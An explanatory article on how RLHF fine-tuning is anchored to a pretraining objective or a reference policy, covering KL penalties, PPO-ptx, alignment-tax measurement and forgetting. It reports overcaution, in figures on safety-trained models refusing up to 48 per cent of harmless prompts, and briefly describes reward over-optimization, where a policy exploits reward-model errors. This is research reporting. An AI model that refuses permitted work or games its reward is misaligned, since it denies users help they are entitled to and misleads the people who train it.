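# Anchoring fine-tuning to the pretraining objective or to a reference policy

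## How preference training works and where drift enters

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, it learns to predict a very large body of general text and picks up grammar, facts, translation, some code and much else. The later stages, together called post-training, turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and gives answers people prefer. Post-training is meant to change the model's behaviour, but some of the change is unwanted, and abilities from pretraining can weaken. Researchers call all movement away from the earlier state drift, including the intended changes. An anchor is any loss term or procedure that holds the model near an earlier state.

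### From predicting text to earning reward

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text:

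L(θ) = − average of log π_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ denotes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and π_θ denotes the probabilities they produce. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01, it is 4.6 nats. On general text, this quantity is the pretraining loss. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. It repeats this many thousands of times.

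A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made from the same base, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

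In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. Post-training reshapes that distribution. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three-step post-training recipe that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and most later work builds on it.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on them with the same next-token loss used in pretraining. The loss on held-out examples stopped improving after the first pass through the data, but the team trained for sixteen passes because human ratings kept rising.

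Next comes the reward model, which stands in for human judgement. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI then took a language model, removed its final layer and trained it to output a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and response. For a preferred response y_w and a less preferred y_l, the loss is

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where σ, the logistic function, turns the difference in scores into a probability that a person would prefer y_w. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means 88 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues also checked how well such models predict people. Reward models agreed with labelers from their own training group on about 72 per cent of comparisons and with labelers from a new group on about 70 per cent. Labelers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. So the reward model was roughly as good a guide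 as another contractor, which still leaves it at odds with any given person on more than a quarter of pairs.

In the third step reinforcement learning trains the policy against this score. The algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), run on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The policy writes a response and the reward model scores it. A further network, the value function, estimates what score to expect. The amount by which the response beats that estimate is its advantage, A. PPO makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more likely and those of worse ones less likely. To keep any one update small, it tracks the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the batch, and maximises

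min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A )

If ε is 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20 per cent within that batch adds nothing to the objective. The method is "proximal" only in the sense that the clip keeps the policy near the one that generated the latest batch. That comparison point changes with each batch, so many small steps can still take the policy far from where it started. Keeping it near a fixed starting point requires a separate term. Ouyang and colleagues used a per-token penalty for distance from the SFT model. A frozen earlier model used this way is called the reference policy.

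Direct preference optimization (DPO, 2023) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model or sampling during training. The penalised objective has a known optimum, and DPO uses it to work back to the reward. It trains on the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For each response, DPO computes how much the log-probability has risen relative to the reference policy. The loss depends only on the gap between these two figures and pushes the preferred response's figure up relative to the rejected one's. Lambert points out that the probabilities of both responses often fall, the rejected one faster, and that the probability they lose may go to responses that appear nowhere in the data. DPO is simpler than PPO, but it still leaves room for the same drift.

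Many recent models are also trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward model is replaced by a program that checks answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The rest of the training loop is the same.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The usual measure of distance between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

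It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, since swapping P and Q changes the result. Take a prompt with two possible answers. The reference policy gives them equal probability, Q = (0.5, 0.5), and after training the policy favours the first, P = (0.9, 0.1). Then

KL(P||Q) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

KL(Q||P) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

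The two sums compare the same pair of probabilities for each answer but weight the comparison differently. KL(P||Q) averages over samples from P, the trained policy, and is called reverse KL here. KL(Q||P) averages over samples from the reference and is called forward KL. These names depend on which distribution is being trained. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) applies them to the case where one distribution stays fixed and the other moves.

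The weighting determines what each direction of KL can detect. Reverse KL rises when the policy produces something the reference would almost never produce. Forward KL, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) puts it, penalises the policy for giving too little probability to what the reference supports. A simulation in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) illustrates the first case. The reference is a bell curve, and the policy is the same curve shifted slightly, which gives a divergence of 0.043 in either direction. Moving 5 per cent of the policy's probability to a new peak six standard deviations away, representing behaviour the reference almost never shows, raises reverse KL to 0.745 but forward KL to only 0.094.

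For the opposite case, suppose the reference gives some kind of answer 5 per cent of the time and the trained policy never gives it, while the other answers keep their relative proportions. Forward KL is infinite. Reverse KL is only −log 0.95, about 0.05 nats, because it averages over answers the policy samples, so the missing answer adds nothing to it directly.

People often call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* qualifies these labels by noting that the two directions favour different solutions when the model family is too limited to match its target. A sufficiently flexible model trained only to minimise either divergence would match the reference exactly. In preference training, the reward pulls the policy away from the reference, so an exact match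 is no longer possible and the direction matters again.

Reinforcement learning mostly uses the reverse KL because, as *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains, it can be estimated using only samples from the policy being trained, which the algorithm already generates. The estimate for each sampled response is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference. Training on a fixed dataset uses the forward KL, with the data in place of the reference. Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* that the SFT loss equals the forward KL from the data to the policy plus a constant, and the same algebra applies to the pretraining loss.

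### Why unscored behaviour moves

A reward model scores only responses to the training prompts. For InstructGPT, more than 96 per cent of those prompts were in English. Open-ended generation made up 46 per cent of the reward model's prompts, and answering questions from a supplied text made up under 3 per cent. If no prompt asks the policy to translate French, the reward neither encourages it to translate well nor penalises it for getting worse.

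That would be harmless if each ability had weights of its own. But the same weights serve all of them, so a step that improves one response changes the probabilities of many others. To a first approximation, a training step of size η on new material changes the loss on an old task by

−η (g_old · g_new)

where g_old and g_new are the two gradients and the dot is their inner product. If they point in broadly the same direction, the old task improves for free. If they are perpendicular it stays put, and if they conflict the old task gets worse.

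*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) tested this account. The researchers sorted questions into those a model already answered correctly and those it got wrong, then trained it on the second group. The model learned the new answers but lost some of the old ones. Among the old questions whose gradients conflicted with the new material, most of the forgetting occurred in the third with the strongest conflict, and little in the third with the weakest. The experiment used supervised training on facts, so it supports the mechanism in general but does not measure the size of the effect under PPO.

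Shared weights can also carry useful changes over to prompts unlike most of the fine-tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, though such prompts were very rare in its fine-tuning data. An anchor strong enough to prevent any change in unscored behaviour would presumably have prevented this generalization too.

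### Three troubles under one name

"Drift" covers at least three ways for training to go wrong, and a remedy for one may do little for another.

The best-known source of drift is the exploitation of errors in the reward model. Training pushes the policy toward high-scoring responses, and some of the highest scorers are responses the reward model overrates. This leads to reward over-optimization, in which the learned score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert's examples are wordy, confident answers that help nobody, and rare tokens repeated because the reward model happens to score them highly. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimized policy may score just as well on new prompts, because the fault is in the reward model. Lambert judges that rewards a program can verify are much less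 prone to over-optimization, though the checking program can also have exploitable flaws.

Preference training can cause forgetting even when the reward has no errors, because a reward that judges chat responses perfectly still doesn't measure reading comprehension. During InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, scores fell below GPT-3's on reading-comprehension tests, a test of everyday inference and French-to-English translation. Severe cases are known as catastrophic forgetting, a term from older research on neural networks. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) attributes them to updates that overwrite parameters earlier tasks depend on. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) documents forgetting across a wide range of post-training pipelines. It is hard to say how much forgetting goes unnoticed, because most of the earlier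 studies reviewed in *CapTrack* (2026) tested only a small share of the capabilities that matter in use and focused heavily on factual knowledge.

The third problem is narrowing, where the policy keeps giving good answers but fewer kinds of them. A test that takes one answer per question can miss this. *SAGE* (2026) describes how it happens in RLVR with a reverse-KL penalty. The update multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, so probability concentrates on solutions that were already likely under the reference, and rarer lines of reasoning become less likely.

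*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a forward-KL penalty, though called mode-covering, need not prevent a policy from concentrating on one strategy. Let β be the strength of the penalty and Δ the gap in average reward between the best strategy and the next best. If the reference policy gives the best strategy probability p, then at the optimum all other strategies together keep at most β(1 − p)/Δ. With β = 0.01, p = 0.2 and Δ = 0.5, the best strategy rises from 20 per cent under the reference to at least 98 per cent. The others keep a nonzero probability, which is all that forward KL strictly requires, but a user would rarely see them.

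### Four kinds of anchor

Mixing in pretraining text adds the pretraining loss to the preference objective, as in OpenAI's PPO-ptx, so that each update also trains the model to predict general text. A KL penalty reduces the reward more as the policy moves further from a frozen reference policy. Early stopping ends training before the policy has moved further than its developers want, or selects a checkpoint saved before that point. Weight averaging is done after preference training ends, and combines the model's parameters from before and after that training into a single model.

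## The alignment tax and how it is measured

Comparing these anchors requires measuring what a model loses in preference training. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the "alignment tax" into the effort and money that alignment takes, the time it adds before release, and the performance a model loses compared with an unaligned baseline. Only the performance loss shows up in test scores, and it is the part of the tax that an anchor can reduce.

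### A difference between two models

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes the tax as a subtraction:

tax = Φ(θ_pre; D) − Φ(θ_safe; D)

Here Φ is the score on an evaluation suite D, θ_pre is the weights of the pretrained model, and θ_safe is the weights after safety training. A positive result is a loss in score, and a negative result is a gain, sometimes called an alignment bonus. The size of the tax is therefore defined only for a given pair of models, evaluation suite and prompting method.

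Other papers define the alignment tax differently. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures it relative to the model just before safety training and sets any negative result to zero. This measure cannot register an improvement, and averaging it over several runs would overstate the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which assumes something that experiments should settle.

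The drop in performance from the pretrained model to the final one is the sum of the drops during SFT and reinforcement learning, so a paper that uses the SFT model as its baseline leaves out any drop during SFT. OpenAI measured InstructGPT's regressions against GPT-3, the pretrained model.

### Reasoning models and the choice of baseline

The baseline matters a great deal for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Safety training often comes after reasoning training, and the reasoning ability lost as a result is called the safety tax. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss by fine-tuning s1.1-32B, a reasoning model derived from Qwen-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. The pairs came from either DirectRefusal, which has a short, fixed line of thought before each refusal, or SafeChain, which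 has long reasoning. The reasoning score below averages two mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers (%) | Tax against s1.1-32B | Tax against Qwen-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 40.76 | 16.7 | – | – |
| s1.1-32B | 63.40 | 60.4 | – | −22.64 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.8 | 30.91 | 8.27 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8 | 7.09 | −15.55 |

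After SafeChain training, the model scores 7 points lower than s1.1-32B but nearly 16 points higher than Qwen-32B-Instruct. The first comparison isolates the effect of the safety training, while the second measures the whole change from an ordinary assistant to a safety-trained reasoning model. The safety result also depends on the baseline. The final model gives harmful answers half as often as s1.1-32B but almost twice as often as Qwen-32B-Instruct.

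Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, ran a similar test on the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. Training on DirectRefusal cut the model's average reasoning score from 57.8 to 18.5. When the model reworded the same examples before training on them, the score fell only to 48.7. The average safety score fell from 99.5 to 96.3. Most of the 39-point loss in reasoning therefore came from how the examples were written rather than from learning to refuse harmful requests.

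The measured tax can vary even for the same dataset. Xie and colleagues' model lost 17 points when trained with STAR-1, another safety dataset. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a different 7B reasoning model trained with STAR-1 lost 4 points on a different set of benchmarks.

Sun and colleagues compared several safety methods on models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. With existing methods, the change in the average score on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests ranged from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 9.0. Their own method removes the part of each safety update that conflicts with the reasoning gradient. It raised the average by 1.5 points on the smallest model, lowered it by 0.7 on the middle one and raised it by 0.5 on the largest. But the team also trained these models on mathematics and coding problems, so the scores include any benefit from that extra training. A model trained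 only on those problems would be a better baseline for measuring how much the safety training reduces performance. Sun and colleagues use that baseline in their mathematical analysis of a single training step, but their main results compare each model with its starting point.

### Prompts and model size in Anthropic's 2022 study

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that the tax could become a bonus as models grew. They trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, to give responses that people judged helpful and harmless. They tested each model zero-shot, with only the question in the prompt, and few-shot, with solved examples before the question.

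Tuning made the small models worse on a wide range of tests. The 13B and 52B models scored higher than their untuned versions zero-shot and about the same few-shot. The exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the large models did not improve.

One plausible reason for the gap between the two prompts is that solved examples show an untuned model what sort of answer to give, which the tuned model has already learned from preference training. If so, part of the zero-shot bonus came from better use of knowledge the model already had. The coding results fit this explanation. Preference training raised the 52B code model's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, although the human feedback contained very little code. But the untuned code model did slightly better than the tuned one when its prompt included a couple of code examples.

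These models had almost no explicit anchor. Bai and colleagues mixed in no pretraining data, and their KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1. A reward difference of 0.1 raises the reward model's predicted preference only from 50 to 52.5 per cent. The team suspected the penalty was unnecessary.

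Model size may not fully explain the split between small and large models. Nearly all the preference data came from 52B models, so the reward model was trained on few responses like those of a small model. The multiple-choice format also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. The benchmarks did not include translation, one of the areas where InstructGPT had regressed.

### Lost abilities and suppressed ones

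A model can score lower without losing an ability. It may know the answer but write it in a form the scoring program rejects, skip the working it needs, or refuse. Bai and colleagues had this problem when testing for gender bias. Their tuned models were more than ten times less likely than untuned ones to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word, which left too few cases to measure. Rewording the sentence solved the problem.

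*Spurious forgetting* is a fall in performance without a loss of the underlying knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model on one task and then another. Accuracy on the first task fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 within the first 150 steps of training on the second. The researchers then tried to recover performance on the first task from checkpoints saved along the way. Recovered accuracy, on a stricter measure, stayed near 100 per cent for those 150 steps and was still 96 per cent at the end of the second task. If training had erased the knowledge, recovered accuracy should have been near zero.

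*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes this recovery as brief training on a few old examples, and notes that a different prompt can also bring abilities back. Several checks could separate the two cases:

- Give both models the same few-shot prompts. If the gap between them shrinks, some of the loss was probably a matter of format or habit.
- Count refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.
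- Retrain briefly on a few examples of the old task and test on others. This needs a control, because a model that never had the ability might learn it just as fast.

Recovering an ability with a prompt is good evidence that it survived, but failing to recover it is weaker evidence that it was lost, because a better prompt might have worked.

Models learn to refuse especially easily. Xie and colleagues found that ten training examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that the model already recognised harmful requests. Models can also start refusing harmless requests. After safety training, Sun and colleagues' 7B model lost only 0.7 points on reasoning and coding tests, but it refused 48 per cent of harmless prompts that superficially resembled dangerous ones, up from 5 per cent. An alignment tax calculated from mathematics and coding scores would have missed nearly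 all of this increase. When the team added harmless prompts to the training data, refusals of harmless prompts fell to 22 per cent and the safety score fell from 99 to 96.

### What a model can do, will do and does on instruction

*CapTrack* organises its test suite around this distinction. The CAN tests cover what a model can do when prompted well, including knowledge, reasoning and work in other languages. The WILL tests cover what it does by default, such as whether it attempts a request and how much it writes. The HOW tests cover how reliably it follows instructions, formats and the rules for using tools. The suite uses 28 existing benchmarks and 52 measures, 14 of which rely on another language model as judge.

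The researchers took seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and trained them further on legal or medical material. They used SFT, DPO, or both in sequence. Their baseline was each model as its developer had released it, so the results don't measure any performance lost in the original post-training. They report changes as percentages of the baseline score, so a fall from 50 to 45 is a 10 per cent drop, which the studies above would report as 5 points.

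In a comparison under matched training conditions, SFT caused much more forgetting than DPO, lowering scores by 12.66 per cent on average, compared with 2.71 per cent for DPO. The forgetting was not limited to knowledge. After SFT on legal data, Llama models lost 4.3 per cent on knowledge and skills but up to 29.4 per cent on multilingual tests. Gemma models became 54.9 per cent less willing to attempt incomplete requests, and their answers became 39.3 per cent less wordy. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

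Some of these losses were reversible. SFT cut Llama's instruction-following score by 13.5 per cent, but applying DPO afterwards reduced the loss to 1.7 per cent. SFT may have suppressed the ability without removing it, though DPO could also have taught it again.

Standard benchmarks can miss these changes. An 80B Qwen model trained on legal data gained 0.4 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 0.7 per cent on IFEval, which tests instruction following, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4 per cent. *CapTrack*'s averages should also be read with care, because they count shorter answers as forgetting even though many users would prefer them. *CapTrack* acknowledges that some changes are trade-offs whose value depends on the application.

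### Forgetting against gain

The easiest way to get a low alignment tax is to train less, since a model that hasn't been fine-tuned has none. Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. If two methods stop at different rewards, a difference in their taxes may reflect only how far each model has moved from its starting point.

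A high alignment tax does not guarantee a gain in safety. When Huang and colleagues trained LIMO32B, a reasoning model, on SafeChain, its GPQA score fell by 8 points and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

Researchers can compare methods fairly by running each at several settings, plotting loss against gain, and finding which method loses least at the same gain. A result is on the Pareto frontier if no other result is at least as good on both measures and better on one. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) plots SFT and DPO this way, using six checkpoints from each training run. Its tax is the unintended change in a model's other values when training targets one of them, but the same kind of plot works equally well for capabilities. SFT and DPO produced different curves, which one checkpoint from each could not have shown.

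Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to choosing training data. They define forgetting, F, as the fall in average score across five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, coding and mathematics. Alignment gain, R, is the rise in the share of held-out preference pairs for which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. They look for the subset of the data that maximizes R − F.

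Their method, BALIGN, scores each pair on three features. The first is how strongly the reference policy favours one response over the other. If it favours the preferred response, there is little left to learn, and if it strongly favours the rejected one, reversing that takes a large change in the weights. The second is the difference in length between the responses, which can inflate an update without adding information about quality. The third is how much vocabulary the pair shares with general benchmark questions.

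The team tested each feature by sorting the pairs into five groups according to that feature and training a separate model on each group. Forgetting rose from 0.08 points in the lowest-risk group to 3.48 in the highest when they sorted by the reference policy's preference, and from 0.38 to 2.19 when they sorted by length difference. Shared vocabulary made little difference to forgetting, but the alignment gain fell from 3.80 points to 1.67 as shared vocabulary increased.

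The main experiment used the preference data that Bai and colleagues had released. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to be helpful:

| Training data | Forgetting F | Gain R | R − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 43,835 pairs | 5.35 | 3.76 | −1.59 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 | 3.16 | 1.07 |
| 5% chosen by Selective DPO | 5.18 | 5.64 | 0.46 |
| 5% chosen by OGS | 1.07 | 2.09 | 1.02 |
| 5% chosen by BALIGN | 0.86 | 4.61 | 3.75 |

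Selective DPO chooses data only to improve alignment, while OGS is also meant to protect general abilities. BALIGN produced more gain and less forgetting than OGS. Selective DPO produced more gain than BALIGN but also caused more forgetting, so neither is better on both measures. R − F puts BALIGN well ahead, but only because it treats one point of preference accuracy as worth one point of general ability. An untrained model scores zero on R − F, which is higher than the score for training on all the data.

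Much of the reduction in forgetting came from using less data. With the same batch size and number of passes, training on 5 per cent of the pairs takes about 50 updates instead of about 1,000. Training on a random 5 per cent reduced forgetting by 3.26 points, and using BALIGN's selection reduced it by another 1.23. When the same model was trained to be harmless, it forgot only 0.15 points less with BALIGN than with random selection, but it gained 10.82 points with BALIGN and 7.00 with random selection.

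Kim and colleagues then varied β, the setting that controls how closely DPO holds the policy to its reference, from 0.01 to 0.5. BALIGN stayed on the frontier throughout, which is stronger evidence than its lead at any one setting. However, the gain on the other axis measures only which of two existing responses the model assigns a higher probability. As the previous section explained, DPO can widen the gap between their probabilities while making both responses less likely. Human ratings of what the models write could rank the methods differently.

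## Mixing the pretraining loss into preference training

Choosing preference data well reduces forgetting, but the preference loss still doesn't reward the model for keeping old abilities. When OpenAI's first InstructGPT runs scored below GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation, Ouyang and colleagues added a term that trains the policy on passages from GPT-3's pretraining data while it also trains on the reward. They named the method PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" normally means the models it produced.

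### Two anchors in one objective

PPO-ptx maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

The first average is over customer prompts x and the policy π's responses y to them. The second is over passages z from the pretraining data.

In the first average, r(x, y) is the reward model's score and the part after the minus sign is the KL penalty. Suppose a response scores 1.5, and its log-probability is 10 nats higher under the policy than under the SFT model. With OpenAI's β of 0.02, the penalty is 0.2, which reduces the score to 1.3.

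The last term is the log-probability of general text. Raising it is the same as lowering the pretraining loss, and OpenAI gave it a coefficient γ of 27.8. OpenAI also trained models with γ set to 0, which it called "PPO". Those models still have the KL penalty, so comparing them with PPO-ptx measures what pretraining text adds to a KL penalty.

The KL penalty is computed only on responses to the training prompts, and it discourages divergence from the frozen SFT model even when the change is an improvement. The pretraining loss is computed on pretraining data and does not compare the policy with a frozen model, so the policy can achieve a lower loss than GPT-3 did.

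*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a simple model to show why old text has to be in the training data. Treat the policy as a mixture that produces old behaviour a share s of the time and new behaviour the rest of the time, with no overlap between the two. If SFT uses only new examples, the loss depends on s through −log(1 − s), which keeps falling until s reaches zero and the old behaviour is gone. If a fraction λ of the examples are old, that part of the loss becomes

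−λ log s − (1 − λ) log(1 − s)

and its lowest point is at s = λ. Ten per cent old data preserves a ten per cent share of old behaviour.

A real language model is less constrained than this mixture because its output depends on the input. It can continue a web page in one way and answer a customer in another, so it can keep both behaviours, which interfere with each other only because they share weights.

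### One update and its cost

OpenAI started reinforcement learning from a GPT-3 model trained for two passes over the human-written demonstrations, with 10 per cent pretraining data mixed in. This model was also the reference policy for the KL penalty. The SFT baseline in the paper's results is a different model, trained for sixteen passes over the demonstrations.

In each iteration, the policy wrote responses to 512 prompts and the reward model scored them. OpenAI split the responses into eight minibatches of 64 and made one update for each:

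1. Compute the PPO gradient from the 64 scored responses.
2. Compute the gradient of the pretraining loss on randomly drawn passages. With eight passages per response, that is 512 passages.
3. Multiply the text gradient by 27.8 and add it to the PPO gradient.
4. Change the weights once, using the sum.

Where the pretraining gradient conflicts with the reward gradient, it cancels part of the change that the reward alone would have caused. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) defines the objective as the clipped PPO objective plus a weighted log-probability of pretraining text, so the clip limits only the reward term.

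A full run had 256,000 responses, which makes about 4,000 updates and two million passages. Adding eight passages of pretraining text per response only doubled the training time, because each response already takes a lot of computation. The policy has to write it token by token, and the reward model, value function and reference policy then have to process it.

Using eight pretraining passages per response was a compromise. With four, the pretraining loss often rose during training, so the anchoring was too weak. Early results with 32 suggested better human ratings, but training took several times as long. Even with the pretraining text included, training the 175B model took 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

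Mixing in pretraining text also made training more stable and less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every PPO run for the 1.3B and 6B models diverged once the learning rate went above about 8 × 10⁻⁶.

### What the text recovered

OpenAI tested the models on public benchmarks, both zero-shot and few-shot. SQuADv2 asks questions about a passage, some of which the passage does not answer. DROP also supplies a passage, but its questions require steps such as counting or comparing numbers. For both, the score is F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the expected one. The translation score is BLEU, which measures similarity to a human translation. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, and its score is accuracy. These are the results for the 175B models:

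| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 0.781 | 0.753 | 0.743 | 0.807 |
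| HellaSwag, few-shot | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.820 |

In zero-shot evaluation, PPO lowered the SQuADv2 score by 20.6 points, and mixing in pretraining text recovered 16.2 of them. On translation, it recovered about 10 of the nearly 15 points lost, but on DROP it recovered only 2 of 14.

Most of the decline in zero-shot DROP scores was already present after SFT, when the model scored 11.7 points below GPT-3. PPO started from a different SFT model than the one in the table, so the scores do not show exactly how much of the decline came from each stage. They do suggest that a term added during reinforcement learning came too late to prevent most of it.

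In the few-shot row, where the prompt includes four worked passages, the SFT model scored slightly above GPT-3 on DROP, which suggests that SFT did not remove the underlying ability. The zero-shot loss may therefore come largely from answer format. For a DROP question about which age group had the second most people, the expected answer is "25 to 44". A model that replies "The second largest age group was 25 to 44" is right but gets only about half the maximum F1. Demonstrations written for customers may well teach a model to answer in full sentences.

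In the smaller models, the benefit depended even more on the prompt. At 1.3B, mixing in pretraining text raised the few-shot SQuADv2 score from 48.1 to 58.3, close to GPT-3's 58.9. It made almost no difference zero-shot, where PPO scored 45.4 and PPO-ptx 45.5, against GPT-3's 52.0. At 6B, PPO-ptx scored slightly lower than PPO on zero-shot DROP (10.6 against 12.3).

One explanation is that a few-shot prompt looks like a document with a repeating pattern, which is the kind of input the pretraining loss covers. An instruction without examples looks more like a customer's request, where the reward has more influence. OpenAI did not test this explanation.

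HellaSwag is the only test in the table where PPO-ptx clearly beat GPT-3. It is also the closest to the pretraining objective, since the evaluation picks the continuation to which the model assigns the highest probability per token. Some of the improvement might have come from training on two million more passages. Training GPT-3 on the same passages without reward would have shown how much, but OpenAI reported no such control.

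Adding pretraining text did not greatly change how often labelers preferred the model's responses, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than PPO on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3.

### Why not just raise the KL penalty?

Increasing the KL penalty would be simpler than mixing in pretraining data. OpenAI compared the two methods on the 1.3B model, using SQuADv2 and DROP.

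It first varied γ. A coefficient of 20 or more reversed the regressions, a result that fits the final model's few-shot scores better than its zero-shot scores. Raising γ also lowered the reward on held-out prompts, but within a certain range the abilities returned with only a small loss of reward. Human ratings hardly depended on the exact value. The team chose 27.8 because it worked at all three model sizes.

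It then set γ to 0 and raised the KL coefficient β in steps up to 2.0, which is 100 times the default. At that setting, the response in the earlier example would lose 20 points of reward instead of 0.2. The reference policy was GPT-3 itself, so the penalty pulled the policy toward the model whose abilities OpenAI wanted to recover. The regressions remained at every value of β, and the reward fell sharply at high values. Using the SFT starting model as the reference gave similar results.

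Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the pretraining data were critical. This is likely because the penalty was computed on customer prompts, which rarely involved reading comprehension or translation, so a policy could match GPT-3 closely on those prompts and still get worse at other tasks.

The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the data, because PPO-ptx also used a different loss and many more training examples than the runs with a strong KL penalty. Computing the KL penalty on pretraining passages would help separate these effects.

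The KL penalty was still needed when pretraining text was mixed in. OpenAI varied the penalty coefficient β again with the text included and compared human ratings. Responses were poor at β = 0 and at β = 2.0, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. This would be expected if the two anchors address different problems. A policy can predict web pages well and still exploit the reward model on customer prompts, where the KL penalty applies.

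Mixing in the pretraining loss did not prevent regressions indefinitely. OpenAI trained the 1.3B PPO-ptx model for 512,000 responses instead of 256,000, with three random seeds. Its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below, even though the pretraining loss kept its full weight throughout. The longer training also did not improve human ratings.

### Old faults return with old abilities

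The pretraining loss rewards accurate prediction of text, including text that is false or offensive. OpenAI's results on truthfulness show the cost. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. With six example questions and answers in the prompt, these were the shares of true answers:

| Model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
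| 1.3B | 0.312 | 0.546 | 0.297 |
| 6B | 0.220 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| 175B | 0.284 | 0.755 | 0.712 |

In the 1.3B model, the pretraining text erased the entire gain from preference training. The larger models kept most of theirs with this prompt. But when OpenAI added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, the 175B model's truthfulness score was 0.944 with PPO and only 0.610 with PPO-ptx. Fewer refusals to comment could explain part of that drop, since a refusal counts as true, but not all of it, because the share of answers that were both true and informative also fell, from 0.588 to 0.315.

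The scores come from language models trained to judge the answers. According to the paper's acknowledgements, these scores overstated the gains of the PPO models, but human raters also found the smallest PPO-ptx model (1.3B) slightly less truthful than GPT-3.

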